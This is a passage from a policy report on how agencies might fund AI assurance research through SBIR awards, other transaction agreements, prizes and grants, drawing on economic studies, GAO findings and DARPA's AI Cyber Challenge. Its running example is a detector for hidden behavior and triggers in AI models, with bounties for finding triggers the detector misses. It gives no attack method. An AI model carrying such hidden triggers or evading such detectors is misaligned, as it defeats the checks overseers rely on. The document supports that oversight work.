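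Open topics attracted younger companies, more of them from places like Silicon Valley, so the difference in results might have come from the applicants. Howell and colleagues tested this on 507 companies that had applied to conventional topics before applying to an open one. Winning an open award still raised their chance of a defense contract by about 15 percentage points. The effect on venture capital was less certain in this group.

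The researchers also used software to measure how much the proposals within each conventional topic differed. Winning a conventional topic did more for a company's patents when the topic had drawn a wide range of proposals, but the range had no clear effect on venture capital. The patent result is encouraging for the Air Force's new focused topics, which leave the solution to the company, though nobody has tested those topics directly.

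Open topics probably succeeded because companies know about technologies the military has not thought to ask for. A company can then show investors that it has a potential defense customer. The effects were also somewhat larger for companies outside the aerospace and defense sector, which often have civilian products to adapt.

There are several reasons to be careful with the numbers. The contract estimate is very uncertain. The study also matches awards to later contracts by company, so a contract may be for a different technology. Aevum, one of its examples, won a $50,000 open award in July 2019 and a $4.9 million Air Force launch contract that September. The award was for a three-month study that had barely begun, so it is unlikely to have done much to win the launch contract. Such cases should not bias the comparison, because companies just below the cutoff for an award can also win unrelated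 contracts, but they show that a later contract is a loose measure of whether the research was useful. Another reason for caution is that one of the four researchers, Jason Rathje, also worked for the Air Force.

The Air Force study found no effect from Phase II awards either. This finding doesn't justify abolishing them, because the prospect of winning a Phase II award, which averaged about $830,000, may help Phase I winners attract investors.

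### Do repeat winners produce anything?

The Air Force results give some support to critics of "SBIR mills". Winning a first conventional award made a company more likely to win further SBIR awards but no more likely to win other defense contracts. Howell adds in her NBER summary that awards at both departments seem to displace private investment in larger companies that win many of them.

The National Academies' *Review of the SBIR and STTR Programs at the Department of Defense* (2026) was much more favorable. It compared 5,919 companies that won defense SBIR or STTR awards between 2012 and 2020 with more than 34,000 that did research for the government without such an award. The winners were about 20 percentage points more likely to get other defense contracts. The advantage was modest for companies with one or two Phase I awards and much larger for those with five or more.

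The National Academies review also found that 55% of the companies that won Phase I defense awards from fiscal 2012 to 2023 won only one. Companies that had won more than 50 in the previous five years received 13% of the awards. From 2012 to 2018, about 60% of these frequent winners' Phase I projects led to a Phase II award, compared with 45% to 50% for other companies.

The committee saw this as evidence that experience is an asset, and recommended against limits based on the number of past awards. But it acknowledged that its comparison cannot show that the awards caused the success. A very capable company would win both SBIR awards and other contracts even if neither helped it get the other. A high rate of progress to Phase II is also weak evidence of usefulness, because Phase II is another SBIR award.

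The two studies can be reconciled because the Air Force study estimates the effect of one more award on a company near the cutoff for winning, while the National Academies review describes the kinds of companies that win often. The review undermines the claim that frequent winners produce nothing the military wants, but it does not show that another award to one of these companies does any good.

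According to the review, companies that received $13.5 billion in defense SBIR and STTR awards also received $59.2 billion in other defense contracts, or more than $4 for every $1. The $59.2 billion was further government spending, so the committee warned that it is not a return on investment. Only 15% of the award winners got contracts for procurement rather than more research.

### How many firms to fund, and how to share the gains

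Comparing companies just above and below an award cutoff can show whether an award helps the company that wins it, but not how many companies an agency should fund. To study that question, Bhattacharya (2021), in *An Empirical Model of R&D Procurement Contests*, modeled the Navy's SBIR program as a multistage contest.

In the model, companies choose how much effort to put into Phase I, which affects how valuable their idea turns out to be. About 40% of them go on to Phase II, where their effort affects how cheaply they can deliver the product. At most one then wins a Phase III contract. The company and the Navy share the surplus, which is the product's value to the Navy minus the cost of delivering it.

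Nobody can observe that surplus directly, so Bhattacharya inferred it from contract data. A $10 million Phase III contract implies that the product was worth more than $10 million to the Navy and cost the company less than that to deliver. Higher spending on research in Phase II suggests that the company expected a more valuable result.

Companies kept about half the surplus, according to a summary of the study in Microeconomic Insights. Suppose the engineers' detector was worth $10 million to the Navy and cost $4 million to deliver. The surplus would be $6 million, and the engineers would receive $7 million, which is the delivery cost plus half the surplus. Their $3 million share would have to cover any research costs the Navy had not already paid.

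The model can estimate what would happen if the Navy changed the rules. Here the gain is the change in total surplus after research costs, whoever receives it:

| Change | Gain in total surplus |
|---|---|
| Give companies 61% of the surplus | 11% |
| Combine Phases I and II | 23% |
| Invite more companies to the later phases | 25% |
| Make companies share Phase I breakthroughs with competitors | 47% |

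More companies in the later phases would help because much of the uncertainty remains after Phase I. If each detector had a 30% chance of working, independently of the others, two teams would give the Navy a 51% chance of at least one working detector, and four would give it a 76% chance. The gain is smaller in practice because, with more teams, each is less likely to win the contract and so has less reason to work hard. In the model, more competition is still better after accounting for this effect.

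These changes would not benefit the Navy, however. The Navy would maximize its own share, after paying for research, by giving companies only 34% of the surplus and cutting competition to about half its current level. An agency that looks after its own budget may therefore fund fewer teams, and pay them less, than would be best for the public.

These results assume that companies spend on research only when they expect it to be profitable. The Navy never varied its rules at random, so the gains are simulated rather than observed. The figures also apply to only one service over one period. The ranking of the changes is probably more useful than the exact percentages.

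For AI assurance, the largest gain in the table, from teams sharing what they learn, would also be the hardest to obtain under SBIR. If one team found that its detector failed on a certain kind of trigger, every other team would benefit from knowing. But SBIR protects a company's data from competitors for at least 20 years, so an agency that wanted teams to share their findings would need their consent or a different instrument. The agency would also have to reward teams for sharing, or they would have less reason to look for breakthroughs.

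### What happens after an OT prototype

No similar estimate exists for OTs. Agencies choose OTs for projects that seem to suit them, so a difference in results between those projects and ones under ordinary contracts may have nothing to do with the type of agreement. Comparing applicants just above and just below a cutoff would require a ranking of winners and losers, but some OT competitions leave only a consensus report and a memo.

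The Defense Department does not know how many of its prototype OTs led to production because, as GAO found, the federal procurement database has no reliable way to identify standard production contracts that followed a prototype. The department asks its offices to report those contracts by hand. For fiscal 2023 they reported 48, but only seven were standard production contracts, and most of the others were OTs. Officials said they had accidentally left a field out of the form.

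GAO also examined 18 weapon systems that had used prototype OTs:

- Ten had moved or planned to move to standard contracts for further development and then production.
- Two planned to use the rule that allows follow-on production without a new competition.
- Two planned to deliver satellites through a series of prototype OTs, without a separate production stage.
- Four had no settled path. One of these was an Army howitzer program that had been canceled because its gun could not withstand repeated firing.

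GAO chose the 18 from Army missile defense and artillery and from military space programs, so the proportions do not apply to OTs in general. Officials liked the freedom of an OT while working out what to build, but once they were buying in quantity they wanted more insight into costs and more protection against overpaying, so the return to standard contracts is not necessarily a sign of failure.

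This reason carries less weight for software. Once engineers have a working detector, another copy costs almost nothing, though maintenance and updates can still be expensive. One of the two programs that planned to use the follow-on rule was a command system for missile-warning satellites, and officials said the rule suited it partly because the system was small and mostly software. They also estimated that flexible procedures, including oral presentations, had cut two to three months from an expected five-month selection process. Figures for the time an OT saved are rare, and this one is the officials' own estimate for one program.

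A production award does not prove that a prototype worked well, so counting production awards can overstate how many projects succeeded. In 2018, the department awarded a prototype OT for a new computer system to support background investigations, and planned to have it fully in use in 2019. The system was delayed, but it received a production OT in 2021 and had cost $324 million under that agreement by April 2025. GAO had earlier found that the responsible agency lacked a reliable schedule and cost estimate.

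### RAND's case studies and newer work

RAND, a policy research organization, has studied defense prototype OTs since their early years. In *Assessing the Use of “Other Transactions” Authority for Prototype Projects*, Smith, Drezner and Lachow (2002) reviewed projects that began between 1994 and 1998. Congress had authorized prototype OTs because some companies with advanced commercial technology refused to work under the usual rules.

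*Prototyping Using Other Transactions* (Mayer, Arena and colleagues, 2020) covers more recent Air Force experience, drawing on earlier research, interviews and seven case studies. According to the publisher's synopsis, participants said that OTs gave them more freedom to talk to industry and to tailor their solicitations and agreements. The researchers recommended better training, more information sharing and rewards for staff who take sensible risks.

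These recommendations suggest that the benefits of an OT depend heavily on the people who write it. An official who has only used standard contracts may copy their terms into an OT and gain very little. But seven cases are too few to show how often this happens, and people who chose an OT may be biased in its favor. Interviews also cannot show what the same project would have produced under a standard contract.

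The most relevant newer study, *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025), concludes that reforms intended to bring commercial practices into defense purchasing have not yet produced the promised results. It also describes an early success, in which DARPA used its first OT to give $4 million to a start-up that went on to design a very fast gallium arsenide microchip.

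There is good evidence that other transaction agreements make some projects easier to set up, but little evidence on whether the resulting research is better.

### When a finding has no buyer

Most of these studies judge research by whether the company raises money, patents something or sells to the military. Those measures suit some AI assurance work. If several agencies buy a company's monitoring system, the sales are a reasonable sign that the system meets a need. The SBIR results probably apply to such work too, because a small early award can help investors judge an unfamiliar tool, and an open topic lets a company offer a test that the agency did not know it needed.

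The measures in these studies suit a safety finding much less well. If the engineers showed that detectors like theirs miss hidden behavior that arises in ordinary training, nobody would invest in that result or sign a production contract for it. The project would have failed by these measures, even though its finding could stop many organizations from relying on a detector that does not work.

A National Academies committee pointed out that a technical failure can save money by leading the Defense Department to redirect or stop a line of research, and that counts of later contracts don't capture those savings. The committee also criticized a 2022 rule from Congress that requires companies with more than 50 Phase II awards over ten years to show an average of $250,000 per award in private sales or investment. Sales to the Defense Department do not count. A company with 60 such awards would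 need $15 million from private sources to avoid limits on its new awards, even if the government was the only customer for its evaluations.

Bhattacharya's model has a similar gap because it measures a product's value by its worth to the military. A finding that mainly protects civilians would therefore add little to the total. The case for funding more teams and sharing their results may be stronger for safety research than the model implies.

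Sales can also overstate a tool's quality. An AI developer, or an agency in a hurry to deploy a system, might prefer an evaluator whose tests the models usually pass, so a more lenient tool could sell better. A detector that finds nothing may satisfy its customers for years, because its failure is harder to notice than a broken radio's.

Patent counts can also mislead as a measure of results. Howell's summary for NBER describes a study of researchers at 22 universities whose fields lost federal funding. Their chance of being named on a patent doubled, but they published less, partly because private funders took over and kept more of the rights. Such a cut would more likely be a loss for safety research, where other people need to read and check the results, even though patent counts alone would make it look like an improvement.

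An agency could instead ask whether a second team had reproduced a finding, whether a developer had changed a model because of it, or whether an official had delayed or canceled a deployment. It could also retest each tool a year later on models developed since the tool was built. These measures would give credit to research that finds problems, but they take more work than counting contracts, and some depend on developers being candid about why they changed a model.

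A cutoff study on assurance awards alone will be hard to run because there are so few. Suppose an agency compared 20 winners with 20 companies that narrowly lost, and other teams later reproduced a useful finding from 10% of the losers and 22% of the winners. That would be two companies against four or five, a difference that could easily arise by chance. The Air Force study needed more than 2,000 companies. Agencies could pool their results over several years, but only if they keep the scores of every applicant, including those they reject. The Air Force accidentally destroyed several years of its own SBIR evaluation records in 2016.

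## Compared with prizes and grants

There are so few assurance awards to study that economic theory is a useful starting point for deciding when a prize or grant would work better than an OT or SBIR award. An OT or SBIR award can lead to a contract to supply the team's invention, and that contract may be worth more to the team than a cash prize.

### A prize or the next contract

Che, Iossa and Rey (2017), in *Prizes versus Contracts as Incentives for Innovation*, modeled a buyer that wants someone to invent something and someone to supply it afterward. The best inventor may not be the cheapest supplier. Applied to the six engineers and their hidden-behavior detector, the model runs as follows:

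1. The agency announces how it will pay and how it will choose a supplier.
2. The engineers decide how hard to work. More effort makes a valuable detector more likely but does not guarantee one. The agency cannot observe their effort, but it can observe the detector's value and prove it to a court.
3. Several companies, including the engineers' own, work out what it would cost them to run the detector across the agency's offices. Each knows only its own cost.
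4. The companies bid, and the agency chooses a supplier and pays.

The agency has to pay the supplier more than its cost, because a company with low costs would otherwise have no reason to reveal them. Economists call the extra an information rent. Since the agency must pay this rent to some company anyway, it can favor the engineers for the contract when their detector is good, so that the rent rewards their research. The drawback is that a cheaper supplier will sometimes lose the contract.

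If the agency knew every company's costs, it would not have to pay any supplier more than its costs, so it would have no extra profit to direct to a particular company. A cash prize would then be the better reward, because it would not affect the choice of supplier.

In the formal version, θ is a company's cost, G(θ) is the chance that its cost is θ or less, and g(θ) is the matching probability density. The agency should compare ordinary companies as if each one cost

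θ + G(θ)/g(θ)

where the second term reflects the rent. For the inventor it should use

θ + (1 − min{β(v), 1}) × G(θ)/g(θ)

Here v is the value of the invention, and β(v) is the incentive value to the agency of paying the inventor a dollar. β(v) rises with v and is negative for poor results, because rewarding them weakens the incentive to work. The inventor has an advantage over other bidders once β(v) is above zero, and the agency should also pay a cash prize once it is above one.

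Che and colleagues illustrate this with two suppliers, one of them the inventor. The table applies their example to inventions and costs of up to $10 million, in a case where the agency badly needs the inventor to make an effort:

| Value of the invention | When the inventor beats its rival | Cash prize |
|---|---|---|
| $2.5 million | Only if its cost is less than half the rival's | None |
| $5.8 million | If its cost is less than 1.5 times the rival's | None |
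| $8 million | If its cost is less than twice the rival's | $1.6 million |

Even in the last row, the chance of getting the contract is worth more to the inventor than the prize, at about $2.3 million on average. This is why Che and colleagues treat the contract as the main reward and cash as a supplement. They cite the Defense Department's rule on follow-on production OTs as a real example of this approach.

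Cash matters more when many companies could supply the product at similar cost, because competition then leaves little excess profit for the agency to direct to the inventor. It also matters when inventors cannot supply the product themselves. A university laboratory that invents a detection method may not want to run a support desk for it, so the agency should pay the laboratory a prize and hire another supplier.

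The paper puts SBIR in this category, describing it as a program that separates research from supply. SBIR fits that description poorly because a Phase I award can entitle a company to Phase III work without competition. SBIR also uses the next contract as a reward.

### When the buyer cannot verify the result

The model assumes that everyone can see and verify the value of the invention. Che and colleagues defend this assumption with examples such as a faster medical test or a vehicle that uses less energy. A security tool that repairs software flaws comes fairly close to meeting it, but the hidden-behavior detector does not, because the agency cannot count the natural triggers that the detector misses.

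Che and colleagues also consider a weaker assumption, in which the agency knows what the invention is worth but cannot write that value into its rules for choosing a supplier. Favoring the inventor still works, as long as the agency awards a contract only when the invention is good enough. The engineers then work hard because a poor detector would lead to no contract. A cash prize that is the same whatever the result does not give them this incentive.

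For much assurance research, the agency itself may not know what the result is worth. A milestone payment, prize or follow-on contract can then reward a detector that works only on the models used to test it. A follow-on contract is slightly safer because the agency pays over several years and can stop if it later learns that the detector missed something, whereas a prize is harder to recover once paid.

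Neither reward suits a negative finding, which leaves the agency with nothing to buy and would not win a prize for the best detector.

*Brave New Data* (2026), a theory paper, models the related case of paying an expert to search for evidence. The best contract in the model can pay nothing when the expert finds no proof either way. Finding nothing is still informative if the expert searched as hard as possible, but much less so if the reward was too small to justify a hard search.

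Suppose an agency offers a $50,000 bounty to anyone who finds a hidden trigger in an AI model. If a proper search costs $20,000 and has a 10% chance of success, the expected reward is only $5,000, so few people would search seriously. The agency would then learn almost nothing about the model if nobody claimed the bounty. It would need to offer at least $200,000 to make a search worthwhile.

### How many teams a prize attracts

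The same arithmetic determines how many teams enter a competition. Suppose n equally good teams each spend c to compete for a single prize V. Each has a 1/n chance of winning, so a risk-neutral team enters if

V/n ≥ c

If the prize money totals $2 million and each team spends $250,000 to compete, up to eight teams will enter. A ninth would reduce each team's expected prize to about $222,000, less than it spends.

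At eight teams, the agency pays $2 million and the teams do $2 million worth of research. It could get the same amount of research by giving eight teams $250,000 each. The main difference is in who bears the losses:

| | One $2 million prize | Eight $250,000 awards |
|---|---|---|
| Research paid for | $2 million, if eight teams enter | $2 million |
| Best team | Gains $1.75 million | Breaks even |
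| Each of the other seven | Loses $250,000 | Breaks even |
| How the agency chooses | Tests the finished work | Reads proposals |
| If every team fails | Keeps the money, if it set a minimum standard | Has spent the money |

A minimum standard discourages entry because it creates a chance that nobody wins. If each team has an independent 30% chance of meeting the standard, seven teams can still expect to win about $262,000 each, but eight can expect only about $236,000, so the eighth would lose money on average by entering.

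Real teams also differ in ability. A team needs at least a 12.5% chance of winning to justify spending $250,000 to compete for a $2 million prize. If a large AI company entered with better models and more computing power, the team might put its own chance at 5%, making the prize worth $100,000 to it on average. The team would do better to stay out, even if its approach was the most original.

Even if all the teams were equally good, the engineers would have a seven in eight chance of not recovering five months' costs. In return, they would not have to write a proposal or follow accounting rules, and they could start as soon as the agency published the competition's rules.

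An agency can reduce the risk by splitting the prize money. With prizes of $1 million, $600,000 and $400,000, three of the eight teams would cover their costs. Che and colleagues conclude that a buyer should never split a cash prize, because each dollar should go to the team whose effort it would increase most. But they assume that teams are indifferent to risk, which is unrealistic for a team of six with a payroll to meet.

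### The AI Cyber Challenge

The AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition that DARPA ran with ARPA-H and that ended in August 2025, offers the closest real-world comparison between funded and unfunded entrants. Teams built AI systems to find and repair flaws in the kind of open-source software that hospitals and power plants rely on.

The competition had two tracks. In one, DARPA gave seven small businesses $1 million each in March 2024 to develop their systems (DARPA 2024). Teams in the open track funded their own work until the semifinal that August. The seven highest-scoring teams in the semifinal each won $2 million and a place in the final. They kept their systems and had 12 months to improve them with the prize money, according to Georgia Tech, which was part of one of the teams.

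| Stage | Recipients | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Small-business awards, March 2024 | Seven companies, $1 million each | $7 million |
| Semifinal, August 2024 | Seven teams, $2 million each | $14 million |
| Final, August 2025 | $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million | $8.5 million |

These sums total $29.5 million, consistent with DARPA's figure of more than $29 million. Only 29% of the money depended on placing in the final. Teams received the rest a year or more earlier, so the challenge was as much a staged research program as a prize.

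Awarding prizes in stages probably made the final affordable for teams. The final's prize money averaged $1.2 million for each of the seven finalists, so a team that spent $2 million preparing for it would have lost money on average without the semifinal prize.

DARPA (2024) listed the finalists as 42-b3yond-6ug, all_you_need_is_a_fuzzing_brain, Lacrosse, Shellphish, Team Atlanta, Theori and Trail of Bits. The list does not give their tracks, so it does not show how many funded companies reached the final. At least one did, because Trail of Bits, a New York security company, had received one of the $1 million awards. Team Atlanta won, Trail of Bits came second and Theori came third.

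Team Atlanta brought together Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, according to DARPA, so it could hardly have qualified as a small business. Team Atlanta and Trail of Bits each received $6 million over the whole competition, because Trail of Bits' early award made up for its smaller final prize.

This doesn't show whether funding small companies works. DARPA chose the seven companies, so they may have been stronger than a typical small entrant. Trail of Bits might have reached the final with its own money. Team Atlanta had Samsung's backing (*Pentagon Contest Develops AI Tools to Find and Patch Dangerous IT Flaws*, Air & Space Forces Magazine), which few open-track teams could match. Every finalist also received $2 million, so all the teams compared in the final had had public money for a year. A proper test would have assigned the early awards at random among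 similar companies, and would have needed far more than seven awards.

The challenge is better evidence about the kind of work that suits a prize. Judges can check a software flaw by triggering it, and check a repair by trying to trigger the flaw again and confirming that the program still works. They don't need to know how any team's system works to do this. At the semifinal, the systems also found a real flaw in SQLite3, a widely used database engine. That discovery is stronger evidence of usefulness than finding planted flaws, because nobody had prepared the answer.

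DARPA also got more public access to the finalists' work than a prize normally brings. All seven finalists had to release their systems as open-source software. Four did so on the day the results were announced, and the other three were due within weeks, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Making release a condition of entry may deter a company that hopes to sell its tool, although a $4 million prize makes up for a good deal of lost revenue.

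A similar contest for hidden-behavior detectors would be harder to judge. An entrant could prove that a model has a natural trigger by setting it off, but could not prove in the same way that a model is clean. The contest would therefore be much more reliable at rewarding entrants for finding problems than for ruling them out.

### What grants do well

Grants suit research whose result nobody can describe in advance. Suppose a mathematician wants to know whether any training method could guarantee that a model does not conceal its goals. The work might lead to a proof that such a method exists, a proof that none can, or the discovery that "conceal" needs a better definition. An agency could not write an acceptance test that covers all three results, and it would have no product to buy afterward.

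A funder can offer a prize once someone has stated the problem exactly, because proof-checking software can then verify a winning entry. But finding the right statement is often the hardest part of theoretical alignment work, and a grant can pay for that part.

Grants also make it easier to report negative findings. A nonprofit with a grant to study detectors would keep its funding after showing that a detector failed, and it could usually publish the failure without asking permission. But the agency has little control over the work, and the researchers may pursue a question that interests them more than it interests the agency. If the work is disappointing, the agency's most practical response is often to refuse to fund the next proposal.

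The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models and funds research on their risks, uses grants this way in its Alignment Project. It opened the project in July 2025 with about £15 million and offered grants of up to £1 million, along with access to cloud computing. The subjects included interpretability, complexity theory, game theory and cognitive science. A panel of researchers can judge whether a question in these fields is a good one, even though a purchasing office would struggle to specify the deliverables.

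Without the computing, a grant of £200,000 would pay for little work on large models. Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic were among the project's backers. Their support gives researchers more resources, but companies with a commercial interest in AI are then helping to pay for research on its dangers. The institute needs to keep them out of decisions about which projects to fund and which findings to publish.

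### The changing terms of US grants

American grants have become less secure than this description suggests. An executive order of August 7, 2025, *Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking* (Trump, 2025), requires senior officials to check that discretionary grants match the administration's priorities. It also requires agencies to include a clause that lets them end a grant for convenience. Crowell & Moring's *Grant Slam* (2025) argues that by ordering the new clause, the administration effectively conceded that most existing agreements did not let it end grants for such reasons.

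The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, then proposed to rewrite the general rules for grants. It published *Regulation for Federal Financial Assistance* (OMB, 2026) on May 29, 2026, together with 41 other agencies and departments. Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026) explains the main changes:

| Subject | Current rules | Proposed rules |
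|---|---|---|
| Choosing projects | Agencies often rely on experts to assess scientific merit | Senior appointees would also check each application against agency priorities and the national interest |
| Ending a grant | Allowed if it no longer serves program goals or agency priorities | Allowed whenever the agency decides that ending it is in the agency's interest |
| Suspending a grant | No equivalent general power | Allowed whenever the agency decides that a suspension is in its interest |

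The proposal would also abolish fixed amount awards, according to Rural Health Information Hub's *Regulation for Federal Financial Assistance* (2026). Without them, an agency that wanted to pay a nonprofit by milestone would have more reason to use an OT.

The case for the changes is that officials who answer to an elected president should decide how to spend public money, and should be able to stop spending it on work that no longer serves a purpose. A purchaser already has similar powers under most contracts. The changes would let an agency stop funding a grantee's work, but would not give it any more right to the grantee's code or data.

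Terms that let an official end a grant by deciding that this is in the agency's interest are a particular problem for assurance research. An evaluator may find faults in a model the government uses or a company it favors, and would know that an official could end the grant. Even if no official ever did so, researchers might choose safer questions.

OMB's proposed grant rule drew almost half a million public comments, and opponents threatened to sue, as Roll Call's *Critics mount offensive against change to federal grant rules* (2026) reported in July. Congress then barred OMB from issuing the rule or anything substantially similar through December 11, 2026, under Section 157 of a stopgap spending law (text published by the Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). The Senate passed the law 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48, according to Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026),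 and the president signed it on September 2.

The hold does not protect existing grants, since agencies can still end them under the current terms. The administration has terminated billions of dollars' worth, often because it thought the work did not match its policies. AIBS, a biologists' organization that opposes the rule, says in *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule* that several agencies are writing parts of the rule into their own policies despite the hold. The National Science Foundation, however, removed provisions that rested only on OMB's proposal from its draft guidance. That is good news for theoretical AI research, which the foundation is more likely to fund than a defense office is.

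As of December 3, Congress had not agreed on what would follow the stopgap. Senate leaders hoped to combine another short-term spending measure with the annual defense policy bill, according to *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026). Unless Congress renews the hold, OMB can issue the rule after December 11. A researcher who applies now for a three-year grant cannot be sure which rules will govern its second and third years.

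### Combining instruments

An agency can avoid some of these problems by combining instruments. The AI Cyber Challenge funded some entrants before holding its contest. On a smaller scale, an agency with $2 million could give eight teams $125,000 each and offer the other $1 million as a prize. If each team spent $250,000, the teams would still break even on average, but a losing team would lose $125,000 instead of $250,000. The agency would have to choose the eight teams from proposals, so the contest would be less open than an ordinary prize, but it could keep a few unfunded places for teams it had overlooked.

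DARPA's CLARA program funds most of its research through milestone payments and adds a small bonus for the best team in each hackathon. This is easier on a small company than relying on prize money, since the bonus is a minor part of its income. But a small bonus also does less than a large prize to attract teams that DARPA didn't select.

The most useful combination for the engineers' detector might be a milestone OT followed by a bounty for breaking it. The agency would pay the engineers to build and test the detector, then pay outsiders who produced a model with a trigger the detector missed. An outsider can prove a miss by setting the trigger off, so the agency would not need to judge anyone's reasoning. The bounty would have to be large enough to justify a serious attempt. The agency should count attempts as well as successes, because an unclaimed bounty is evidence that the detector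 is hard to fool only if people have tried to claim it. Twenty failed attempts by capable teams would be fair evidence.

A grant can also come before a purchase. A university might spend three years working out why detectors miss natural triggers, and publish its theory. A defense office could then use an OT or an SBIR topic to invite companies to build a tool based on that theory. The companies would carry less research risk, so they could ask for lower milestone payments. The agency that paid for the grant might never use the tool, so agencies have good reason to plan such work together.

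The choice also depends on which instruments an agency has and who can do the work, but the following matches are a reasonable starting point:

| Assurance work | Instrument | Reason | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security tool that finds or repairs flaws | Small awards to several teams, then a prize with open-source release | Judges can test every entry the same way, and many approaches may work | Teams prepare for planted flaws, and nobody maintains the winning tools |
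| Benchmark | Milestone OT, with a separate contract for a team that checks the answers and keeps some questions secret | The agency can inspect most of the product on delivery | High scores fail to predict behavior in use, or developers train on the test |
| Red-team service | FAR contract for a stated amount of expert effort, with a bonus for each serious failure confirmed | The agency needs a repeatable service and records of what the testers tried | Officials take a short list of failures as proof of safety |
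| Interpretability research | OT that pays for completed experiments, followed by a bounty for cases the method misses | The team needs negotiated access to models and should be paid for negative findings | The method explains planted behavior but not behavior that arises in training |
| Theoretical alignment work | Grant of several years, with a prize only for problems that someone has stated exactly | Nobody can specify the result in advance, and other researchers need to read it | The agency ends the grant when its priorities change, or the theory never applies to real systems |
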